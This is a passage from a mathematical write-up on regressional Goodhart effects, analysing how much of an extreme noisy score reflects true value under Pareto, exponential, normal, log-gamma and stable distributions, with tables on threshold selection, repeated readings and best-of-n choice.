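The earlier formula for a correlation within a group explains why the families differ. When value and noise have the same distribution, the slope in that formula is one half for all three families. As the cut-off t rises, the spread of the scores becomes negligible compared with the spread of the values for normal and exponential pairs, but for Pareto pairs both spreads grow in proportion to t. For α = 3 and p = 1/2, the spread is 0.87t for the scores and 0.97t for the values.

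The limit of the correlation falls from near √p, when α is just above 2, towards zero as α grows. Zero is also the limit for exponential tails. When α is 2 or less, value and score have infinite variance, so the correlation is undefined. m(t) still behaves as before, and so does M(t) if α is above 1.

The correlation neither vanishes nor turns negative, so this case is neither a weak nor a strong Goodhart's law in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sense. Their theorem on Pareto pairs covers only unequal indices. Half of an extreme score is real on average both here and in the normal case, so the lasting correlation doesn't mean that more of the score is real here. But among accepted Pareto candidates, the highest scorers are still much better on average than those near the cut-off.

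This correlation may be hard to estimate reliably from a sample. For α below 4, the fourth moments are infinite, and a few extreme candidates can dominate the estimated variances and covariance.

### Logarithmic factors

Two tails can have the same index without having a fixed ratio. Write the densities as f_V(x) = L_V(x)·x^(−α−1) and f_X(x) = L_X(x)·x^(−α−1), where L_V and L_X change more slowly than any power of x. A logarithm is one such factor. The theorem of Bingham and colleagues still applies, so for α above 1

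m(t)/t ≈ L_V(t) / ( L_V(t) + L_X(t) )

If L_V/L_X tends to a positive constant, so does the share, even if L_V and L_X both grow without limit. For instance, if value and noise have the same distribution except for scale, the scale formula still holds because log(x/2)/log x tends to 1. But the convergence is so slow that the error in the formula p·t grows like t/log t, so the constant term of Proposition 4.9 doesn't help.

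Log-gamma variables, which Denuit and colleagues use as examples, show what happens when the ratio has no positive limit. A log-gamma variable is e raised to the power of a gamma variable. If the gamma variable has shape k and rate α, the log-gamma density is proportional to (log x)^(k−1)·x^(−α−1) for x above 1. When k = 1, the log-gamma variable is a Pareto variable with index α, and when k = 2, it is the product of two independent Pareto variables with that index.

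Suppose that the value has shape 1 and the noise has shape 2, perhaps because two stages of review each multiply the error. Then

P(V > x) = x^(−α), P(X > x) = (1 + α·log x)·x^(−α)

The density ratio f_V(t)/f_X(t) is 1/(α·log t), so the value's share of a high score t is about 1/(1 + α·log t). This share tends to zero, but with α = 3 it is still about 5% at a score of 1,000, 2.4% at a million and 1.2% at 10^12. The expected value keeps growing roughly like t/(α·log t), faster than t^c for any c < 1. Over the range of scores a selector might see, the share can look much like a small constant.

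If the roles are reversed, the recovered share tends to 1, but recovery is not full because the expected error grows without bound, like t/(α·log t). At a score of a million, the expected error is about 24,000.

The share can also fail to converge. Bingham and colleagues give the example of a density proportional to x^(−2)·(2 + sin(log x)) for x above 1. It isn't regularly varying, because multiplying x by a fixed number changes the factor in brackets by an amount that never converges as x grows. Densities of this kind still add in the same way when two independent variables are summed.

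Replacing the power 2 by 4 gives the value a finite mean. If the noise is an ordinary Pareto variable with index 3 and scale 1, the share at very high scores swings between 30% and 57%, completing a cycle each time the score grows by a factor of 535. The expected value rises throughout the cycle, but at a changing pace.

Replacing log x by log(log x) in the sine makes the density regularly varying, so value and noise have the same tail index in the strict sense. The share still oscillates without converging as the score grows, but the logarithm of the score now increases by a factor of 535 over each full cycle. At any very high score, the ratio f_V(t)/(f_V(t) + f_X(t)) still gives the share accurately.

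## Pareto tails with slightly different indices

If the Pareto tails of value and noise have different indices, the recovered share is either 0 or 1. If the noise tail is only a little heavier, the expected true value keeps rising with the score, but more slowly than the score does. If the noise tail is heavier and the indices differ by more than 1, the expected true value falls back to its ordinary mean.

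Let the noise have tail index α and the value α + g, with g positive, so the noise has the heavier tail. For large t, the ratio of the two densities is

r(t) = f_V(t)/f_X(t) ≈ k·t^(−g), where k = (α + g)·c_V/(α·c_X)

A huge score still consists of one huge component and one ordinary one. The odds that the value is the huge one are about r(t) to 1, as they are with equal indices, but now they shrink as the score rises. When the value is the huge one, though, it is about as large as t. Averaging over both cases gives

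m(t) ≈ (E[V] + t·r(t)) / (1 + r(t))

and since r(t) tends to zero, the size of t·r(t) ≈ k·t^(1−g) decides the outcome. Denuit and colleagues prove the results for value and noise with finite means. If g is between 0 and 1, m(t) grows like t^(1−g), so it has no upper limit but becomes a vanishing share of the score. If g is exactly 1 and k is a constant, m(t) tends to E[V] + k. If g is above 1, m(t) returns to E[V].

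In the following example the noise has index 3, and both distributions start at 1.

| Score | Expected value, gap 0.5 | Expected value, gap 1 | Expected value, gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.56 | 2.47 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 11.7 | 2.65 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 2.66 | 1.25 |
| Without selection | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.25 |

Swapping value and noise gives the results for a heavier-tailed value. The recovered share is then 1. As the score rises, the expected noise grows without limit if the gap is below 1, levels off above its ordinary mean if the gap is 1, and returns to that mean, which is full recovery, if the gap is above 1. The table still applies, with the expected noise in place of the expected value. If the value has index 3 and the noise 3.5, a candidate who scores 1,000 has an expected noise of 36.9 and an expected value of 963.

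Two claims in the actuarial literature conflict with these growth rates. According to Denuit and colleagues, a textbook by Mildenhall and Major suggests that the expected size of the thinner-tailed risk rises with the total only up to some fixed amount, which is false for gaps below 1. Denuit and colleagues also write that m(t) eventually grows faster with a gap between 0 and 1 than with equal indices. Their own formulas imply the opposite, since t^(1−g) grows more slowly than t.

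### Weighting the value by its size

The critical gap is 1 because m(t) is an average of v, and multiplying a Pareto density by v lowers its index by 1. Denuit and colleagues make this argument rigorous using the size-biased value Ṽ, whose density is v·f_V(v)/E[V]. If V is a person's wealth in dollars, Ṽ is the wealth of the owner of a randomly chosen dollar, so the rich are over-represented.

The numerator of m(t) is then

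∫ v·f_V(v)·f_X(t − v) dv = E[V]·∫ f_Ṽ(v)·f_X(t − v) dv

The integral on the right is the density at t of the sum Ṽ + X, where Ṽ is independent of X. The denominator of m(t) is the density of V + X. Since Pareto-type densities add when independent variables are summed, for large t

m(t) ≈ E[V]·( f_Ṽ(t) + f_X(t) ) / ( f_V(t) + f_X(t) )

f_X(t) dominates the denominator for every positive g. The numerator compares f_X with the density of Ṽ, whose tail index is α + g − 1. If g is above 1, Ṽ has a thinner tail than the noise, so f_X also dominates the numerator, the fraction tends to 1 and m(t) tends to E[V]. If g is below 1, Ṽ has the heavier tail and the fraction grows without limit. If g is 1, both terms of the numerator decay as the same power of t and the limit depends on their ratio.

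Full reversion occurs whenever f_V(x) becomes negligible compared with f_X(x)/x, even if the value doesn't have a Pareto tail. Normal and exponential values meet this condition for Pareto noise of any index.

### A gap of exactly 1

At this gap, the limit depends on factors that change more slowly than any power of t. Denuit and colleagues illustrate this with log-gamma variables, whose densities include a power of log x. Let the value have index 4 and shape 3, so its mean is (4/3)³ ≈ 2.37, and let the noise have index 3. If the noise also has shape 3, the expected value tends to twice the mean, or 4.74. If the noise has shape 4, the extra logarithm in its density brings the expected value back toward 2.37, though it is still 2.54 at a score of a million. If the noise has shape 2, the expected value grows without limit, but only like 3.56·log t, and is about 51 at a score of a million.

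For two Pareto variables that start at 1, the constant k equals E[V], so the limit is 2E[V]. Denuit and colleagues compute two such pairs. When the value has index 5 and the noise has index 4, the limit is 2.5 and m(t) rises towards it. When the value has index 2.5 and the noise has index 1.5, the limit is 3.33, but m(t) rises above it, peaks at a score of about 64 (the 0.998 quantile of scores) and then declines. They conjecture from the plot that m(t) approaches this limit from above.

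Their general expansion of m(t) confirms the conjecture and explains why the two pairs differ. For this family, with α as the index of the noise, it gives

m(t) ≈ 2E[V]·( 1 + (α + 1)(2 − α) / (α(α − 1)·t) )

The correction is positive if α is below 2 and negative if it is above 2. Its sign depends on which of two opposing effects is larger. One effect arises because an ordinary component supplies part of the score, so the huge component can be a little smaller than t. The ordinary component has the mean of the noise in the numerator of the size-biased formula, but the smaller mean of the value in the main term of the denominator. This difference raises m(t), and it matters most when α is close to 1 and the noise has a large mean. The other effect lowers m(t), because the denominator also includes the scores that come from huge values. In the second pair the overshoot is tiny, with a peak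 of 3.37 against a limit of 3.33.

### Reversion from above

For gaps above 1, Denuit and colleagues prove that m(t) must decrease somewhere if value and noise are positive. The average of m(t) over all scores and its limit as t grows are both E[V]. If m(t) rose all the way to that limit, it would be below E[V] at every score, and so would its average. Therefore m(t) must exceed E[V] at some scores and then fall.

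The fall can begin well within the range of scores seen in practice. In one of their examples, where value is log-gamma with index 4 and noise has index 1, the expected value peaks at the 91st percentile of scores. Among the top 9% of candidates, a higher score therefore means a lower expected value. Anyone who knew both distributions would choose candidates near the peak rather than the highest scorers. In risk sharing, such a fall rewards participants for exaggerating their losses, so Denuit and colleagues advise against pooling risks whose indices differ by more than 1.

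How quickly the expected value returns to E[V] as t grows depends on the gap g. When g is between 1 and 2, the excess over E[V] still comes from the rare huge values and is about k·t^(1−g), so at a gap of 1.1 it shrinks only like t^(−0.1). When g is above 2, these rare cases matter less than a slight shift in weight toward the larger ordinary values. A candidate with value v needs an error of only t − v to reach t, and the noise density is higher at t − v than at t by a factor of about 1 + (α + 1)v/t. This shift raises the mean by (α + 1)·Var(V)/t.

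If the gap is below 1, m(t) has no upper limit, but it may not rise everywhere. Denuit and colleagues give an example with a Pareto value of index 7 and log-gamma noise of index 6.8, where the expected value falls over a middle range of scores. Still, if the variances are finite, expected value and expected noise can't be negatively correlated over the whole population, because their covariance equals the average of Var(V | U), which is never negative.

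### Selection above a cut-off

Thomas and Kwa prove full reversion for the threshold mean M(t) in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, under conditions that extend beyond Pareto tails. The value must have a finite mean. The noise must be subexponential, which includes log-normal noise. And the value's tail must be thinner by more than a linear factor, meaning that

t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0 for some p above 1

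For two Pareto tails, this holds exactly when g is above 1. It is also the first of Kwa and colleagues' two theorems. They suggest that the cut-off could represent an agent that picks at random among all acceptable actions.

The proof splits the integral much as it does for equal indices, but at a slowly growing boundary h(t) instead of a fixed fraction of t. Values below h(t) again keep their distribution. In the middle range, value and error are both large, which is less likely than a single huge error by more than a factor of t, so this range contributes negligibly even though the value can be nearly t. Above t − h(t), the value alone accounts for almost all of the score. This range contributes about ∫ₜ^∞ v·f_V(v) dv, which must be negligible compared with P(X > t).

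The proof would fail in the last range if the value had a heavier tail. For a positive value, the integral over this range equals E[V]·P(Ṽ > t), where Ṽ is the size-biased value. So the theorem for cut-offs and the theorem for exact scores both depend on how the tail of Ṽ compares with the tail of the noise. The proof also works if P(Ṽ > t) is negligible compared with P(X > t), which is a weaker condition than the one with t^p. This weaker condition covers some pairs with a gap of exactly 1, such as the log-gamma pair in which the noise had the larger shape.

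The theorem leaves open what happens when its condition fails. For Pareto tails with a gap below 1, integrating over the accepted scores gives

M(t) ≈ m(t)·α/(α + g − 1)

so M(t) also grows like t^(1−g). With α = 3 and g = 0.5, it is about 20% above m(t) at a high cut-off. At a gap of 1 the factor is 1, and M(t) has the same limit as m(t).

### Correlation among the accepted candidates

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 5 covers the same pairs but concerns the correlation between value and score among accepted candidates. They assume finite variances. If the value has the heavier tail, the correlation tends to 1 as selection tightens. If the noise has the heavier tail, they report a negative correlation that tends to 0, whatever the difference between the tail indices. They conclude that optimizing the measure then harms the goal.

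For gaps below 1 the sign is wrong. Their formula for gaps between 0 and 2 contains a constant C, which they take to be positive, with a minus sign in front. In the present notation, C has the sign of

α/(α − 1) − (α + g − 1)/(α + g − 2)

The function x/(x − 1) decreases as x grows, so this difference is positive only if α + g − 1 > α, which means g > 1. Their proof covers only that case. For indices 3.5 and 3, the difference is 1.5 − 1.67, which is negative, so the correlation is positive.

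The behavior of m(t) leads to the same correction. Among accepted candidates, the covariance of value and score equals the covariance of m(U) and U. This is positive when the gap is below 1, because m(t) grows like t^(1−g) at high scores, and negative when the gap is above 1, because m(t) falls towards E[V]. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the threshold mean in their appendix while proving the theorem, and it has the same growth rate and limit in these two cases, in agreement with the other two results.

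For any gap g up to 2 other than 1, the correlation shrinks like t^(−g/2). If the gap is below 1, El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, although stricter selection keeps raising the expected value without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi's later paper classes this case as benign. If the gap is above 1, the law is strong and the threshold mean eventually declines, but perhaps only under extreme selection. In an example with a gap of 3.5 and noise 1/256 as wide as the value, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a strong effect only when the accepted fraction falls to about one in four million.

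A correlation near 1 doesn't imply full recovery either. If the value has the heavier tail but the tail indices differ by less than 1, the expected noise grows without limit, yet the correlation still tends to 1 because the spread of the accepted scores grows faster than the noise.

### Do exactly equal indices ever occur?

Two real distributions will hardly ever have exactly equal indices, and any difference, however small, sends the recovered share to 0 or 1. One could therefore object that the fixed share from equal indices applies to almost no real case.

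This is correct about the limit, but a small gap between the indices has a noticeable effect only over an enormous range of scores. Suppose the value has index 3.1, the noise has index 3, and both start at 1. The density ratio r(t) is proportional to t^(−0.1), so between t = 1 and t = 100 it falls only to 0.63 of its initial value.

| Score | Chance of scoring at least this | Share of the score that is real |
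|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 330 | 47% |
| 100 | 1 in 590,000 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 660 million | 34% |
| 1 million | 1 in 8 × 10^17 | 21% |
| 10 billion | 1 in 9 × 10^29 | 9% |

If both indices were 3, the share would be 50% at every score. A funder who assumed this would overestimate the expected quality of a proposal scoring 100 by about a quarter. Assuming a recovered share of zero would produce a much larger error. The equal-index split r(t)/(1 + r(t)), where r(t) is the actual density ratio at t, gives 39.5% at a score of 100, close to the exact figure of 39.8%.

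The funder would also struggle to detect the difference between the indices. A tail index estimated from n observations in the Pareto range has a relative standard error of about 1/√n. Even if the funder could measure values and errors directly, it would need about 7,400 of each in that range for the estimated gap of 0.1 to be twice its standard error.

This defence of the fixed share works only for small gaps. At a gap of 0.5, the share in the first table falls from 36% at a score of 10 to 12% at 100 and 4% at 1,000, so no single fraction describes that range. But partial recovery in the wider sense doesn't require nearly equal indices. For every gap below 1, the expected true value grows without limit, and so does the expected noise when the value has the heavier tail. Indices of 3 and 3.9, for example, are easy to tell apart but still produce neither full recovery nor full reversion.

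Exactly equal indices are also less of a coincidence than they may seem, because rescaling errors or adding several together changes their tail constant but not their index.

How much a small mismatch matters depends on the family of tails. For exponential tails with rates of 1.1 and 1, the density ratio falls by a factor of about 20,000 between t = 1 and t = 100, so the expected value levels off at scores where the Pareto share has barely changed. For normal variables, the value's expected share is the same at every score, whatever the two variances. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.1 and the value 1, the value's density at 10 is only about 1/5,000 of the noise's, but on average 45% of a score of 10 is still true value. A high normal score comes from a moderately large value and a moderately large error, so the chance that either reaches 10 alone hardly matters. With Pareto tails,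 one component has to reach a high score nearly alone, and the ratio of the densities at that height determines how often that component is the value.

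## The distribution behind the average, and what a second reading adds

If value and noise have the same distribution, the expected true value is half the score, whatever that distribution is. But the spread of the true value around that average depends on the distribution. Given a score of t, a normal value lies close to t/2, an exponential value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and t, and a Pareto value is equally likely to be nearly t or of ordinary size.

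Suppose a proposal scores 20. The table compares normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, exponential variables with rate 1, and Pareto variables with index 3 and scale 1.

| Given a score of 20 | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 5.77 | 8.40 |
| Chance that the value is at least 5 | almost 100% | 75% | 51% |
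| At least 8 | 99.8% | 60% | 50% |
| At least 12 | 0.2% | 40% | 50% |
| At least 15 | almost 0 | 25% | 49% |
| At least 18 | almost 0 | 10% | 41% |

In the Pareto case, as in the exponential case, the standard deviation grows with the score t. It approaches t/2, because the value is nearly t/2 away from its expected value whether the value or the noise is huge.

These differences matter to a funder who needs the quality to exceed some minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the funder wants to be 95% sure of it, a score of 12.3 is enough in the normal case, but the exponential case requires a score of 100. In the Pareto case no score is high enough, since the chance never exceeds 52%. With a minimum of 15 and a score of 20, the order reverses. The funder then has almost no chance of getting the required quality in the normal case, but nearly an even chance in the Pareto case.

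Lehtomaa shows that if value and noise are both log-normal with the same parameters, a very high score splits as it does in the Pareto case.

### When the share is the same at every score

When value and noise have different distributions, m(t) is usually a fixed share of t only in the limit, but for some pairs m(t) = c·t holds exactly at every score. The characteristic function of a variable V, φ_V(u) = E[e^(iuV)], helps identify these pairs. It determines the distribution of V, and the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions.

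Assume that both means are finite. The share is exactly c at every score if V − cU has mean zero given any score, which is equivalent to

E[(V − cU)·e^(iuU)] = 0 for every u

Since V and X are independent, E[V·e^(iuU)] equals −i·φ_V′(u)·φ_X(u), and E[U·e^(iuU)] equals −i times the derivative of φ_V(u)·φ_X(u). Substituting these and dividing by φ_V(u)·φ_X(u) gives

(1 − c)·φ_V′(u)/φ_V(u) = c·φ_X′(u)/φ_X(u)

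Both functions equal 1 at u = 0. Integrating from there, as far as neither function reaches zero, gives

(1 − c)·log φ_V(u) = c·log φ_X(u)

So the logarithms of the two characteristic functions must be proportional. Their second derivatives at zero are minus the variances, so if the variances are finite, c must be Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). This is the normal fraction, and it applies to every pair with an exactly fixed share, even a heavy-tailed one. If the mean score isn't zero, c must also equal E[V]/E[U].

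The earlier Pareto pair with index 3 and a noise scale of 2 fails this test. Its ratio of variances gives 1/5, its ratio of means gives 1/3, and its tail constants give a limiting share of 1/9.

If the noise is normal, the condition makes φ_V a power of a normal characteristic function, so a straight-line relationship between score and expected value implies that the true values are normal too. *Measuring Information from Moments* (2021) proves this, including when m(t) has a constant term.

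Lévy processes provide many pairs with an exactly fixed share. A Lévy process is a random quantity that changes over time, with independent changes over separate periods and a distribution of change that depends only on the length of the period. If the change over one unit of time has characteristic function ψ, the change over a period of length a has ψ^a. Let the value be the change over a period of length a and the noise the change over a separate period of length b. The logarithms are then proportional, and

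m(t) = a·t/(a + b)

The same result follows from symmetry. Suppose an insurer's monthly losses are independent and identically distributed, and the year's total is t. Given that total, the twelve months are interchangeable, so the expected loss in each is t/12 and the expected loss in the first quarter is t/4. This holds whether the monthly losses have thin or heavy tails.

Probabilists call a process with this property a harness. Given a harness's path up to one time and from a later time onward, its expected position in between lies on the straight line joining its positions at those two times. Mansuy and Yor recount in *Harnesses, Lévy bridges and Monsieur Jourdain* that Hammersley introduced harnesses to model misalignment in the crystal structure of metals. They also show that, by a 1988 theorem of Jacod and Protter, every Lévy process with a finite mean is a harness.

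Gamma variables with a common rate are one example, with the shape parameter as the length of the period. The earlier sums of a Poisson number of pieces are another, provided the pieces of value and noise have the same distribution. The expected share is exactly fixed even if the pieces are Pareto, although a very high score then almost always comes from one huge piece.

The spread around this expected share depends on the process. Given a score of t, the variance of the value is constant for normal variables, proportional to t for Poisson counts, and proportional to t² for gamma variables. *Bridges of quadratic harnesses* (2009) refers to five Lévy processes with quadratic conditional variances.

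### One formula for the normal and the Cauchy

Stable distributions show most clearly how little the expected share reveals about the split. A symmetric stable variable with index α, between 0 and 2, and scale s has the characteristic function

φ(u) = e^(−s^α·|u|^α)

If value and noise have the same α, the logarithms are proportional, and

m(t) = t·s_V^α/(s_V^α + s_X^α)

With α = 2, the variables are normal with variance 2s², and the formula gives the usual ratio of variances. With α = 1, they are Cauchy, and the share is s_V/(s_V + s_X). For any α below 2, the tails are Pareto with index α and constants proportional to s^α, so the share is the same as the one found earlier for Pareto tails with equal indices, but here it is exact at every score.

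When α is 1 or less, V has no finite mean, and the derivation above doesn't apply. Miao, Chen and Li (2026) prove the formula for this case too in *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean*. They first show that m(t) is finite. The noise density has a single peak and total area 1, so its height at any point is at most 1 divided by the distance from the peak. The product v·f_X(t − v) therefore stays bounded as v grows, which keeps the numerator of m(t) finite. Their theorem also covers skewed stable variables if value and noise have the same skewness, except when α = 1, where skewness adds a correction. *On Linear Estimators for some Stable Vectors* (2026) also finds that the conditional mean is linear for symmetric stable variables.

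For two Cauchy variables with scale 1, the conditional density of the value is proportional to

1/((1 + v²)·(1 + (t − v)²))

Given a score t, the distribution of the true value has one peak, at t/2, for scores up to 2. Above 2 it has two peaks, at t/2 ± √(t²/4 − 1), with a low point between them at t/2. At a score of 20 the peaks are at 0.05 and 19.95, and the value has only an 8% chance of lying between 5 and 15. The expected value is 10, and the standard deviation is √(1 + t²/4), or about 10.05. For normal variables with the same stable scale, the expected value at this score is also 10, but the standard deviation is 1 at every score.

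Heavy stable tails also change how the estimates vary across candidates. Normally the estimates m(U) are less spread out than the true values, because averaging removes some of the variation. For stable variables with share c, the scale of the estimates is c^(1 − 1/α) times the scale of the true values. With c = 1/2, this factor is 0.71 for α = 2, 1 for α = 1 and 2 for α = 1/2. In the Cauchy case (α = 1), the estimates therefore have the same distribution as the true values, and when α is below 1 they are more spread out. Miao and colleagues prove this in an insurance setting, where sharing such losses by conditional means can make everyone's position riskier.

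### A second reading of the same candidate

Suppose a second reviewer scores the same proposal, with a fresh error that is independent of the first and has the same distribution. If this reviewer also gives a score of t, the conditional density of the value is proportional to

f_V(v)·f_X(t − v)²

When true value and noise have the same normal distribution, a second reading of t raises the expected true value from t/2 to 2t/3, because the prior and the two readings have equal weight. After n readings of t, the expected value is n·t/(n + 1), so it takes nine readings to reach 90% of t.

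For exponential variables with rate λ, the density is proportional to e^(−λv)·e^(−2λ(t − v)), and so to e^(λv) for v between 0 and t. The value is now most likely to be near t, and its expected value is t − 1/λ + t/(e^(λt) − 1). For a high score, this is about t − 1/λ.

For Pareto variables with equal indices, a second high reading nearly settles the matter. If the value were ordinary, both reviewers would have had to make huge errors of about the same size. The odds of this, compared with a single huge value, are about

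f_X(t)² / (f_V(t)·∫ f_X(x)² dx)

which falls like t^(−(α+1)). With index 3 and scale 1, two scores of 20 leave about one chance in 40,000 that the value is below 10. The expected noise is then close to the mean of a density proportional to f_X(x)², which is 7/6.

A second reading that comes out ordinary has an equally varied effect. The table uses the same three pairs as before.

| Readings | Expected value, normal | Expected value, exponential | Expected value, Pareto |
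|---|---|---|---|
| 3 alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 20 alone | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 20 and 3 | 7.67 | 2.16 | 1.52 |
| 20 and 20 | 13.33 | 19.00 | 18.82 |

In the normal case, the expected value after readings of 20 and 3 is 7.67, far from both. In the exponential case, errors are never negative, so the value can't exceed the lower reading. If the lower reading is r, the value's density is proportional to e^(λv) between 0 and r. Adding a higher reading to the reading of 3 raises the expected value from 1.50 to 2.16, whether the higher reading is 20 or 2,000. In the Pareto case, the reading of 20 has almost no effect, because f_X(20 − v) hardly varies over the ordinary range of v.

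Because the errors in the last two columns are one-sided, the value cannot exceed the lower reading. If errors could go in both directions, the value could still be huge if the second error were hugely negative, but this is unlikely with heavy tails. For example, if the value and errors are all Cauchy with scale 1 and the readings are 20 and 0, the chance that the value is near 20 is about 1 in 200.

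A second reading is most useful when a single reading is weak evidence. In the Pareto example with a noise scale of 2, one score of 20 implied an expected quality of only 3.94. If a second reviewer independently gives 20 as well, the expected quality rises to 17.6.

A second reading that agrees with the first can undo even full reversion. For a value with index 5 and noise with index 3, the expected value at a score of 100 was 1.27, but a second independent reading of 100 raises it to 98.8. If the value is normal and the noise is Pareto, however, the value still returns to its ordinary range as the readings grow, for any fixed number of agreeing readings, because the normal density falls faster than any power of t.

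### Errors that the readings share

All of this depends on the second reviewer's error being independent of the first's. If both reviewers rely on the same fabricated result and make the same error, the second score must equal the first. It then adds no information, and the expected value stays at t/2 for all three pairs.

Often only part of the error is shared. Let each error be C + E, where C is the same in every reading and E is independent each time. Repeated readings average out E, but they cannot separate V from C. Suppose value and total error are normal, each with variance 1, and half of the error variance is shared. Two readings of t then give a share of 0.57, compared with 0.67 if the errors were fully independent, and no number of readings can raise it above 2/3.

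With Pareto tails, rare shared errors can dominate what remains. If two very high readings agree, either V or C is almost certainly huge, so the share becomes

c_V/(c_V + c_C)

where c_C is the tail constant of the shared part. If huge errors are as common as huge values, and a tenth of the huge errors are shared, agreement raises the share from 50% to 91%. Further readings leave it there.

Cunningham's example of a product experiment has both kinds of error. Sampling error is close to normal and is independent from one sample of users to the next. Implementation errors have much heavier tails, and running the same faulty code on new users repeats them. An independent implementation is therefore a better check on a surprising result than a larger sample.

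### How credences combine

Bayesian work on conflicting information gives a simple rule for the Pareto column of the table. The rule uses O'Hagan's credence, which is α + 1 for a Pareto density with tail index α. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, extend the definition to all regularly varying densities. They allow the left and right tails to have different credences and assign infinite credence to densities with thinner tails, such as the normal.

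The densities of independent sources multiply, so when sources agree, their credences add. Andrade and O'Hagan conclude that when two groups of sources conflict, the group with the larger total credence prevails. They develop the rule for scale parameters and then give a theorem for the additive model.

With index 3, the prior distribution of the value and each reading all have credence 4. A single reading of 20 conflicts with the prior, and neither is favoured because their credences are equal. A second reading of 20 gives the two readings a combined credence of 8 against the prior's 4, which favours the readings. If the second reading is 3 instead, it agrees with the prior, and those two have a combined credence of 8 against 4 for the reading of 20.

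Desgagné and Angers (2007), in *Conflicting information and location parameter inference*, prove the rule directly for the additive model. They treat the prior as one more source and assume that the readings are independent given the true value, which a shared error would violate. If all sources have the same kind of heavy tail, up to half of the n readings, rounded down, can be extreme without affecting the posterior in the limit, even if they all err in the same direction. In one of their examples, a portfolio manager combines a prior belief with ten experts' predictions of a stock index's return. All eleven sources have Student distributions with 10 degrees of freedom, and so credence 11. If five experts agree with the prior and the other five don't, then as the conflicting predictions become more extreme, the manager's estimate approaches what it would have been without them.

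Their theorem also gives separate conditions for distributions and expected values. The distribution of the value returns to the prior if the prior has a higher credence than the conflicting reading. The expected value returns only if the ratio of the two densities goes to zero even after multiplication by v, so the credences must differ by more than 1. The same critical gap separates slow growth from full reversion in a single score.

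Andrade and O'Hagan's theorem for the additive model requires a gap above 1 even for the distribution, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Two agreeing readings with the same index as the value meet this condition because their combined credence exceeds the value's by α + 1.

Equal credence leaves two peaks, as in the Cauchy example. Andrade and Omey (2013), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, prove a result that gives the weights of the peaks for a wider class of tails. If the noise density f_X is subexponential and f_V(x) is close to a·f_X(x) in both tails, the density of the score is close to (a + 1)·f_X(t) at high scores t. Dividing f_V(v)·f_X(t − v) by this density gives f_V(v)/(a + 1) at any ordinary v. The peak at ordinary values therefore has 1/(a + 1) of the probability, and the peak near the reading has the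 rest. For Pareto tails, a is c_V/c_X, which gives the weights found earlier.

Andrade and Omey extend this result to several outliers and state that the posterior rejects the outlying group completely, but that doesn't follow when the tails are proportional. The same calculation then leaves the ordinary peak with only part of the probability, just as for a single reading.

A tie can also recur with more readings. Suppose the value and all errors are Cauchy with scale 1, and three readings are 20, 20 and 0. The two high readings have a total credence of 4, as do the prior and the reading of 0. The distribution of the value is therefore symmetric about its mean of exactly 10, with equal peaks near 0 and 20. If the value and errors were normal with equal variances, the mean would also be 10, but the distribution would have a single peak there and a standard deviation half that of each variable.

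Exponential tails have infinite credence under this definition, yet a reading with exponential error does not behave like one with normal error. In the table, the reading of 20 had a lasting but limited effect, raising the expected value from 1.50 to 2.16. Andrade and O'Hagan find the same pattern, which they call partial rejection, when a reading is the true scale θ multiplied by an error rather than a true value plus an error. If the error has a Pareto tail with index ρ, the effect of a reading on the density of θ approaches multiplication by θ^ρ as the reading grows.

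With v = log θ, the factor θ^ρ becomes e^(ρv), the same tilt that gave the ceiling on expected value for exponential noise.

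## Choosing the best of many candidates

A funder with n proposals may keep only the highest-scoring one. The winner's expected true value is m averaged over the distribution of the highest score, so the shares found so far determine how much the funder gains from a larger pool. A natural comparison is the proposal the funder would choose if it could see true values.

### How the winner's value grows

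Let value and noise be normal with mean 0, and write e_n for the expected highest of n standard normal draws, which is close to √(2 ln n) for large n. The highest score averages √(σ² + τ²)·e_n, and a share p = σ²/(σ² + τ²) of it is real:

expected value of the top scorer = √p·σ·e_n

Choosing by true value would give σ·e_n. The ratio of the two is √p for every n.

If value and noise are both exponential with rate λ, the highest of n scores is near the level t that one candidate in n exceeds. Solving n(1 + λt)·e^(−λt) = 1 gives t near (ln n + ln ln n)/λ, and on average half of that score is true value. The highest true value among the candidates is near (ln n)/λ, so the ratio of the top scorer's true value to the highest true value tends to 1/2. The ln ln n term makes the convergence very slow. The ratio is 0.66 for a thousand candidates and still 0.55 for 10^16.

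For Pareto tails with the same index α above 1, the highest score averages about Γ(1 − 1/α)·(n(c_V + c_X))^(1/α), where Γ is the gamma function. A share p = c_V/(c_V + c_X) is real. The highest true value averages Γ(1 − 1/α)·(n·c_V)^(1/α). Dividing one by the other gives

ratio → p^(1 − 1/α)

This is more than p because a value that produces the highest score exceeds the errors as well as the other values, so it is larger than the best value usually is.

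The table compares three pairs in which value and noise have the same distribution, so p is 1/2. The distributions are normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with rate 1, and Pareto with index 3 and scale 1.

| Best of 1,000 candidates | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, choosing by true value | 3.24 | 7.49 | 13.5 |
| Expected value, choosing by score | 2.29 | 4.93 | 9.3 |
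| Ratio | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Limit of the ratio | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Candidates needed to make up the loss | 250,000 | 110,000 | 3,300 |

The ratios are similar, but making up the loss takes far more candidates when the tails are thin. In the normal case, choosing by the noisy measurement takes roughly n^(1/p) candidates, which is n² here, to match choosing by true value among n. In the Pareto case it takes p^(1−α) times n, which is 4n in the limit.

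In the normal case, about eleven of the thousand candidates have a true value above 2.29, so the winner is good but rarely the best. In the Pareto case, the winner has the highest true value about half the time and is otherwise usually ordinary.

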